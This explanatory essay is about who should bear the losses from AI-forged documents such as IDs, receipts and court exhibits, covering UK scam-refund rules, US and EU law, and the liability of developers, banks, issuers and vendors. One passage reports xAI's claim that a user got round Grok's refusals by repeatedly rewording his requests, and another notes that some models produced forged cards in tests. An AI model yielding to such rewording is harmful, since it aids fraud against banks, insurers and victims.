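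FinCEN (2024) warned banks about deepfakes in a November 2024 alert. Several of the warning signs it lists don't depend on how a document looks. American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise* mentions a device or location that does not fit the applicant's documents, and a new account that suddenly sends large sums to gambling sites or crypto exchanges. FinCEN also asks banks to include a keyword in suspicious activity reports that involve deepfakes. Counting those reports could eventually give a rough official figure for cases, although it would include fake videos and voices as well as documents.

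In June 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators proposed similar identification duties for companies that issue payment stablecoins, which are crypto tokens designed to hold a fixed value. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) explains that these companies currently count as money transmitters, which must verify identity only for certain activities.

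The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, adopted in 2024, applies from July 2027. It lets a bank verify a customer with an identity document, supported where relevant by independent sources, or with electronic identification that meets EU security standards. Technical standards set the detailed conditions. A bank that hires another company to do the check remains fully liable for that company's work.

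### A forged ID and a £10,000 scam

Suppose a fraudster in the UK opens a bank account with a forged driving licence. A customer of another bank sends £10,000 to the account, thinking they are paying a builder. The fraudster moves the money abroad and disappears.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) requires the victim's bank to refund the victim, ordinarily within five business days, but lets it deduct up to £100. The fraudster's bank must then pay the victim's bank half of the refund. If the victim's bank does not make the deduction, it bears the extra £100 itself.

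| Who bears the loss | With the £100 deduction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | £100 | £0 |
| Victim's bank | £4,950 | £5,050 |
| Fraudster's bank | £4,950 | £4,950 |

The fraudster's bank pays £4,950 whether the forged licence was crude or flawless, and would pay the same if the fraudster had used a genuine one. The regulator charges receiving banks because "they provide the accounts that fraudsters control and use". The charge gives the bank a reason to improve its document checks, but the bank can also save money by spotting suspicious payments or freezing the account sooner.

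The victim can lose more than the £100 that a bank may deduct. The rule caps refunds at £85,000 per claim, and a bank can refuse a refund if it proves that the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning. Banks can't use that exception or deduct the £100 if the victim is vulnerable to the scam. The rule also excludes international payments and payments to crypto exchanges. Some of the best-known forged IDs have turned up at exchanges, including the one from OnlyFake that passed OKX's check.

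A fraudster can also have the victim pay an accomplice's account, then move the money to the forged-ID account. If the £10,000 takes this route, the accomplice's bank owes the £4,950. The bank that accepted the forgery owes nothing under this rule, because the victim did not pay into an account there.

According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), victims got back 88% of the money lost in cases covered by the rule during its first 18 months. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, puts refunds at 65% of losses, up from 54% before the rule. Its figures also include scams outside the rule, which banks refund less often.

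In the US, the same victim would probably bear the whole loss. Federal law generally makes a bank refund electronic transfers made without the customer's permission, but this customer sent the money themselves. The victim could sue the fraudster's bank for opening the account, but US courts usually hold that a bank owes no duty of care to people who aren't its customers. Regulators can fine the bank for weak identity checks, but the fine does not go to the victim. A bank or payment network may still choose to refund the victim.

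The EU is about to move partway towards the UK system. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved new payment rules on 1 December, with a final vote due on 14 December. The rules would make banks refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as the bank. A customer who paid a fraudster posing as a builder would not qualify under that provision.

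### Whether charging the receiving bank works

The UK rule is the best available test of whether banks become more careful when they have to pay. Frontier Economics found that the value of scam payments sent through the UK's main instant payment system was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. Banks and payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

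Firms told Frontier Economics that the rule was an important reason for their stronger controls. Fraud rates fell most at firms where they had been highest, which fits that explanation. But firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway, and the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Some fraud may also have moved to payments the rule didn't cover.

UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, disputes that fraud is falling and reports that this kind of scam grew by 19% in 2025. Some of that increase comes from older investment scams that victims reported late, because UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closed the claim, whereas Frontier Economics used the date of the payment. The increase has continued, however. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives UK Finance's figure for the first half of 2026 as £316 million,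 22% more than a year earlier.

None of these figures shows how many scam accounts were opened with forged IDs. Many scam accounts belong to real people who lend or sell them to criminals, and a perfect document check would not stop that. So although there is fairly good evidence that liability makes banks act, nobody has shown that it reduces the use of forged IDs.

### When an insurer or employer pays

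An insurer that pays on a forged invoice has no other company to share the loss with. In the UK, the Insurance Act 2015 lets the insurer refuse a fraudulent claim, recover what it has already paid and end the policy from the date of the fraud. But recovering money from a claimant who has spent it may cost more than it brings in, so the insurer's other customers cover the loss through their premiums.

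The Australian claimant with eight invoices got nothing, although the loss was partly genuine. British law is more lenient towards a customer who forges proof of a genuine loss. In *Versloot Dredging* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that an insurer must still pay a valid claim even if the claimant supported it with a lie that didn't affect its validity. Someone whose laptop was stolen might therefore still be paid after using an image model to recreate the lost receipt, if it showed the true price.

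An employer that reimburses a false lunch receipt also bears the loss, unless it can recover the money from the employee. Hiring is different because the law also protects the applicant. When US employers check whether a new employee may work in the country, they must accept a document that reasonably appears genuine. An employer that does so in good faith has a defence if the document turns out to be false, but an employer that demands better papers from workers who seem foreign can face a discrimination claim. Few other rules on documents address both the acceptance of false documents and the rejection of genuine ones.

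### Developers and forged documents

No law seems to make an image-model developer liable simply because a customer used its model to forge a document, and no widely reported lawsuit has tested the idea. US criminal law prohibits tools for making false IDs if the maker intends that use, but its definition covers software "specifically configured or primarily used" for making identity documents, which describes a site like OnlyFake much better than ChatGPT.

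The closest cases concern sexual images made with Grok, xAI's model. Minnesota banned tools that generate nude images of real people. *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (MPR News, 2026) reports that the state can fine the companies behind these tools while xAI's challenge continues. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued Grok's makers under consumer protection laws. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states allege the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. Neither court has ruled on the allegations.

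If the states win, a developer that falsely assured customers that its model would not make passports could face a similar claim. Oregon's broader argument would be harder to apply to documents, because a sexual image of a real person harms that person as soon as it circulates, while a picture of a receipt does no harm until someone submits it as proof of a meal.

Developers may also have a defence under Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) said it was undecided whether a generative model legally creates its output or only hosts it. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have since rejected the defence for chatbots, which suggests that it may also fail for image models. A bank would still have to prove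 that the developer owed it a duty and that the developer's model made the forgery, which is difficult without a confession.

Some proposed state laws would let people sue over synthetic media that depicts them, as Ryan, Vance and Boley describe in *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*. Such a law might help someone whose face appears on a forged licence, but not the bank that accepted it.

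### The case for making the recipient pay

A bank can check the picture of a document against the applicant's device, location and later payments, and it decides whether to open the account. It also saves money by serving customers remotely. If the bank pays for its mistakes, it has a reason to weigh these savings against the fraud that remote service allows. The Payment Systems Regulator made this argument about receiving banks, and its rule led some firms to improve their controls.

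Fraud rates also differ widely between firms. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports that, among firms receiving scam payments in early 2024, those outside the 14 largest banking groups had fraud rates 41 times as high by value as those within them. Differences in their customers may contribute to the gap, but its size suggests some firms could do much more.

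The banks reply that they already pay for crimes that begin elsewhere. Ruth Ray of UK Finance said that "only the banking sector reimburses victims, but this is not stopping fraud", and asked online and telecoms companies to take much more responsibility. The Payment Systems Regulator partly agrees, and in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* it promises new data on which platforms fraudsters use to reach victims. The EU's political agreement on its payment rules goes further and would let banks recover refunds from online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

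But these arguments concern the platforms where fraudsters meet their victims, and they apply less well to the forged licence. In the example, only the bank sees both the licence and the account. The argument for making the recipient pay is weaker for a private landlord, who has no payment data and may see one forged bank statement in a lifetime.

### The case for making developers pay

The developer of a hosted model receives the forger's request before the forgery exists, so it can refuse the request or mark the image. It also earns money from the tool and spreads the cost of marking over billions of images. The *AI Labeling Act 2026* (2026), a US Senate bill, would require developers to ensure that users and large platforms can detect AI-made content "without undue financial burden". OpenAI currently doesn't offer its higher checking limits to companies for commercial fraud prevention,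 a gap the bill would address.

Lawyers in Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* make a stronger argument about safeguards, alleging that xAI left out methods that Google and OpenAI use to filter training data. Applied to forged documents, this argument would make a developer liable for falling below its competitors' standard rather than for every forgery. In tests, some models refused to produce a forged card and others produced it, which suggests that such a standard is possible, although even the more cautious models were inconsistent.

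xAI has set out the opposite view in a lawsuit against one of its own users. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* reports the company's claim that Grok refused the man's requests and that he kept rewording them until he got round its safeguards. On this view, the person who deliberately defeats a safeguard is responsible for the result. It is a reasonable argument about one determined user. It is less persuasive if ordinary persistence works, because the developer can then expect many users to succeed.

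A better argument for developers is that realistic documents have legitimate uses. Film-makers need passports as props, banks need false statements to train staff, and researchers who test detectors need thousands of forgeries. A developer that had to pay for every misuse would probably refuse all of these people. Watermarking the images would hinder these users much less than refusal, since an invisible watermark does not spoil a film prop.

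Open-weight models are a harder problem, because a forger who runs one at home can avoid both refusals and marks. California will try to reach some of these models through the sites that distribute them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that from January 2027 the state will bar hosting platforms from offering systems that break its marking rules. But copies that people have already downloaded will remain in use, and template sellers don't need an image model for most of their work.

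### The case for making issuers act

Only the issuer can sign a document. Once a motor vehicle department issues digitally signed mobile licences, banks don't have to judge a licence's printing from a photograph. a16z crypto's *Comment letter permitted payment stablecoin issuer customer identification program* argues that deepfake fraud makes collecting documents unreliable, and asks US regulators to allow state mobile IDs and other digital credentials. The crypto investment firm invests in companies that would have to follow the rule, so it benefits from flexible requirements. The regulators themselves asked whether the rule should mention digital identity and verifiable credentials, according to Cooley's *Agencies Propose Customer Identification Program Requirements for Stablecoin Issuers*.

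The motor vehicle department could reply that it issues licences to show who may drive, and that banks chose to use them for opening accounts and keep the profit. A café has even less reason to pay for signed receipts so that its customers' employers can catch fraud. An issuer's security features also achieve nothing if recipients don't check them, as when nobody scans the signed code on an Aadhaar card.

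It would be fairer to hold an issuer responsible for its own mistakes than for imitations of its documents. If a licensing department gives a genuine licence to an impostor, or its lookup service confirms a false number, a bank that relied on the licence or the lookup has good grounds for complaint. But the department has done nothing wrong if a forger copies the look of an old plastic card.

### The case for making vendors pay

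A vendor that checks documents for hundreds of banks can notice the same forgery template at several of them, which no single bank could do. It also sells its checks as assurance that documents are genuine. If its software accepts a batch of forgeries that share a flaw, the vendor is best able to find that flaw and update the software to catch it for every bank.

Under US rules, a bank can formally rely on another institution's identity check only if that institution is federally regulated, has its own anti-money-laundering duties and certifies its work each year. An ordinary software company does not qualify. A bank can still hire one to run the check, but the bank answers to the regulator for the result.

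A bank could try to recover its losses under its contract with the software supplier, but suppliers commonly limit their liability, often to about a year's fees. Suppose a UK bank pays £1 each for 50,000 checks a year, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to that £50,000. The software then accepts 40 forged licences made from one template, and each account opened with them receives a £10,000 scam payment. The bank owes £198,000 to the victims' banks and can recover at most about a quarter of it from the supplier.

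Vendors have a fair reason for such limits. The bank chooses the cut-off, decides whether to ask for a chip reading and knows how much money will pass through the account. A vendor that had to cover every loss for a £1 fee would raise its price or reject many more genuine customers. A narrower, more workable contract would promise a refund or a fixed payment if an independent test found a miss rate or false rejection rate above the contracted figure. Banks could ask for this now, but most products are anonymous in the government tests that would supply the figures.

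### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid the loss most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent losses when prevention costs less than the harm, and to accept them when it doesn't. If a measure costs *C* and prevents a share *r* of expected losses *L*, it is worth taking when

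$$C < rL.$$

The cheapest preventer is the party whose measure costs least for each pound of loss it prevents. Which party that is depends on the document, as some invented but plausible numbers illustrate.

#### Identity documents

Suppose 100,000 people apply to a bank, 20 of them open accounts with forged IDs, and each of those accounts receives £10,000 from a victim. The losses total £200,000. If reading the chips in applicants' IDs costs an extra 50p per applicant and stops 16 of the 20, the bank spends £50,000 to prevent £160,000 of losses.

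Now suppose that developers make sure the bank can recognise every picture their models generate. About 2% of the fake IDs counted by the vendor Sumsub came from generative tools. If the same is true of the fakes that got through, perfect marking would prevent only about £4,000 of the bank's £200,000 loss. Marking could still be worthwhile because it costs so little, but it can't replace the bank's check. The bank is therefore the best party to hold liable for fake IDs, provided that issuers supply chips or signed licences for it to read.

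#### Receipts

Suppose employees submit 100,000 receipts, of which 200 are fake. If each fake is for $101, the average for the AI-made receipts that AppZen flagged, the employer loses $20,200. Having a manager who costs $30 an hour spend five minutes on every receipt would cost $250,000, more than twelve times the loss.

AppZen, also a vendor, reports that 70.8% of the fake receipts it catches are made with AI. If software could still read a mark on half of those, it would catch about 35% of the fakes and prevent about $7,150 of losses. Checking for marks would then be worth up to 7 cents per receipt, and automated software could plausibly do it for that price. For purchases that employees pay for themselves, the cheapest prevention therefore comes from developers who mark their images and expense companies that check for the marks. For purchases on a company card, the employer already has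 the payment record and can prevent the loss more cheaply than developers or expense companies can.

#### Court exhibits

A litigant who offers a genuine payment screenshot can usually produce the phone, the original file or the bank record with little effort. The other side often has no access to any of these. It therefore makes sense to expect the party offering the screenshot to produce them when there is good reason to doubt it.

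Assigning responsibility to the party who can prevent a loss at the lowest cost works less well when that party is the forger, who could prevent it by not forging the exhibit but doesn't want to. Courts have to deter forgers with penalties. An outside record-holder, such as the bank named on a screenshot, can often settle the matter in minutes if the court orders it to answer. Developers can help by marking generated images, but an unmarked exhibit could still be false. The party who could prevent the loss at the lowest cost may also be too poor to act, such as a tenant who has changed phones and can't afford a lawyer to obtain the records.

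### What evidence would change the answer

The calculation for IDs depends heavily on the 2% figure. If 70% of the missed forgeries were made with models whose developers mark their images, and every mark survived, marking would prevent £140,000 of losses, almost as much as reading chips would. The case for putting more of the burden on developers would then be much stronger.

Companies' existing counts can't show how many missed forgeries AI developers' checkers would catch, because they include only the fakes that the companies caught. A better study would start with accounts that banks later closed for fraud, confirm with the issuers which IDs were false, and run the original files through every major developer's checker. Developers would also have to search their own records for images that weren't marked as AI-generated. A random audit of accepted applicants would be less efficient.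 If there were 20 missed forgeries among 100,000 applicants, an audit of 5,000 would find about one.

The second uncertainty is the cost of issuer checks. The bank in the example should read chips at 50p per applicant, but not at £2, because the cost would then exceed the losses prevented. The full cost includes business lost when customers give up, staff time spent helping people without a suitable phone, and the issuer's own spending. A large bank could introduce chip reading in some regions a year before others and compare fraud, costs and abandoned applications. Researchers would also have to track fraud at neighbouring banks, since forgers who move there reduce the first bank's losses without reducing total fraud.

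### Honest people whom a check rejects

A rule that charges banks only for missed fakes encourages them to reject more genuine customers. Suppose a stricter cut-off would catch one more forged ID but reject another 50 honest applicants. If the forger's account would have received one £10,000 payment, the bank would save £4,950 under the UK rule and lose only the 50 applicants' future business. If it owed each of them £100, the stricter cut-off would cost £5,000, and the bank would do better to keep the old cut-off or offer a quick second check.

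No general rule entitles applicants to compensation when their genuine documents are rejected as fake. In the UK, a bank that refuses to refund a scam victim must give written reasons, and the victim can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A rejected applicant can also complain, but may get nothing if the bank followed a reasonable procedure. EU data protection law gives people the right to have a human reconsider certain important decisions made by software alone. It also provides compensation for violations, but honestly mistaking a genuine licence for a fake may not be one.

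When a US bank refuses to open an account because of a report from a credit bureau or similar company, it must tell the applicant, who can then dispute errors in the report. The bank may have no such duty when it refuses because of its own judgement of a photograph of the applicant's licence, so the applicant might never learn that glare on the licence caused the refusal.

Insurance customers in the UK have a somewhat better remedy. They can claim damages if an insurer takes unreasonably long to pay a valid claim, but the insurer has a defence if it had reasonable grounds to dispute the claim. An employee dismissed over a genuine receipt can bring an unfair dismissal claim. The tribunal will ask whether the employer reasonably believed the employee was guilty after a reasonable investigation, so an innocent employee can still lose. A detector score alone should do little to support that belief,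 given how many flagged receipts are genuine.

When a bank rejects an applicant's genuine document as a forgery, each of the four parties can plausibly say that someone else should compensate the applicant. The bank made the decision, the vendor supplied the wrong verdict, the issuer provided no better way to check, and image models made the genuine document look suspicious. It is most practical for the bank to pay the applicant first, because the applicant dealt with it directly. The bank could then recover part of the cost from the vendor if their contract allowed it.

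Setting a sensible payment would require researchers to follow up rejected applicants, establish how many were genuine, and record what they lost as a result. A person who opens an account elsewhere the next day has lost very little, but someone who misses a rent payment because no bank will accept their passport may lose their home. Such a study could measure the harm, but deciding whether bank customers, taxpayers or the rejected people should bear it is a political choice.
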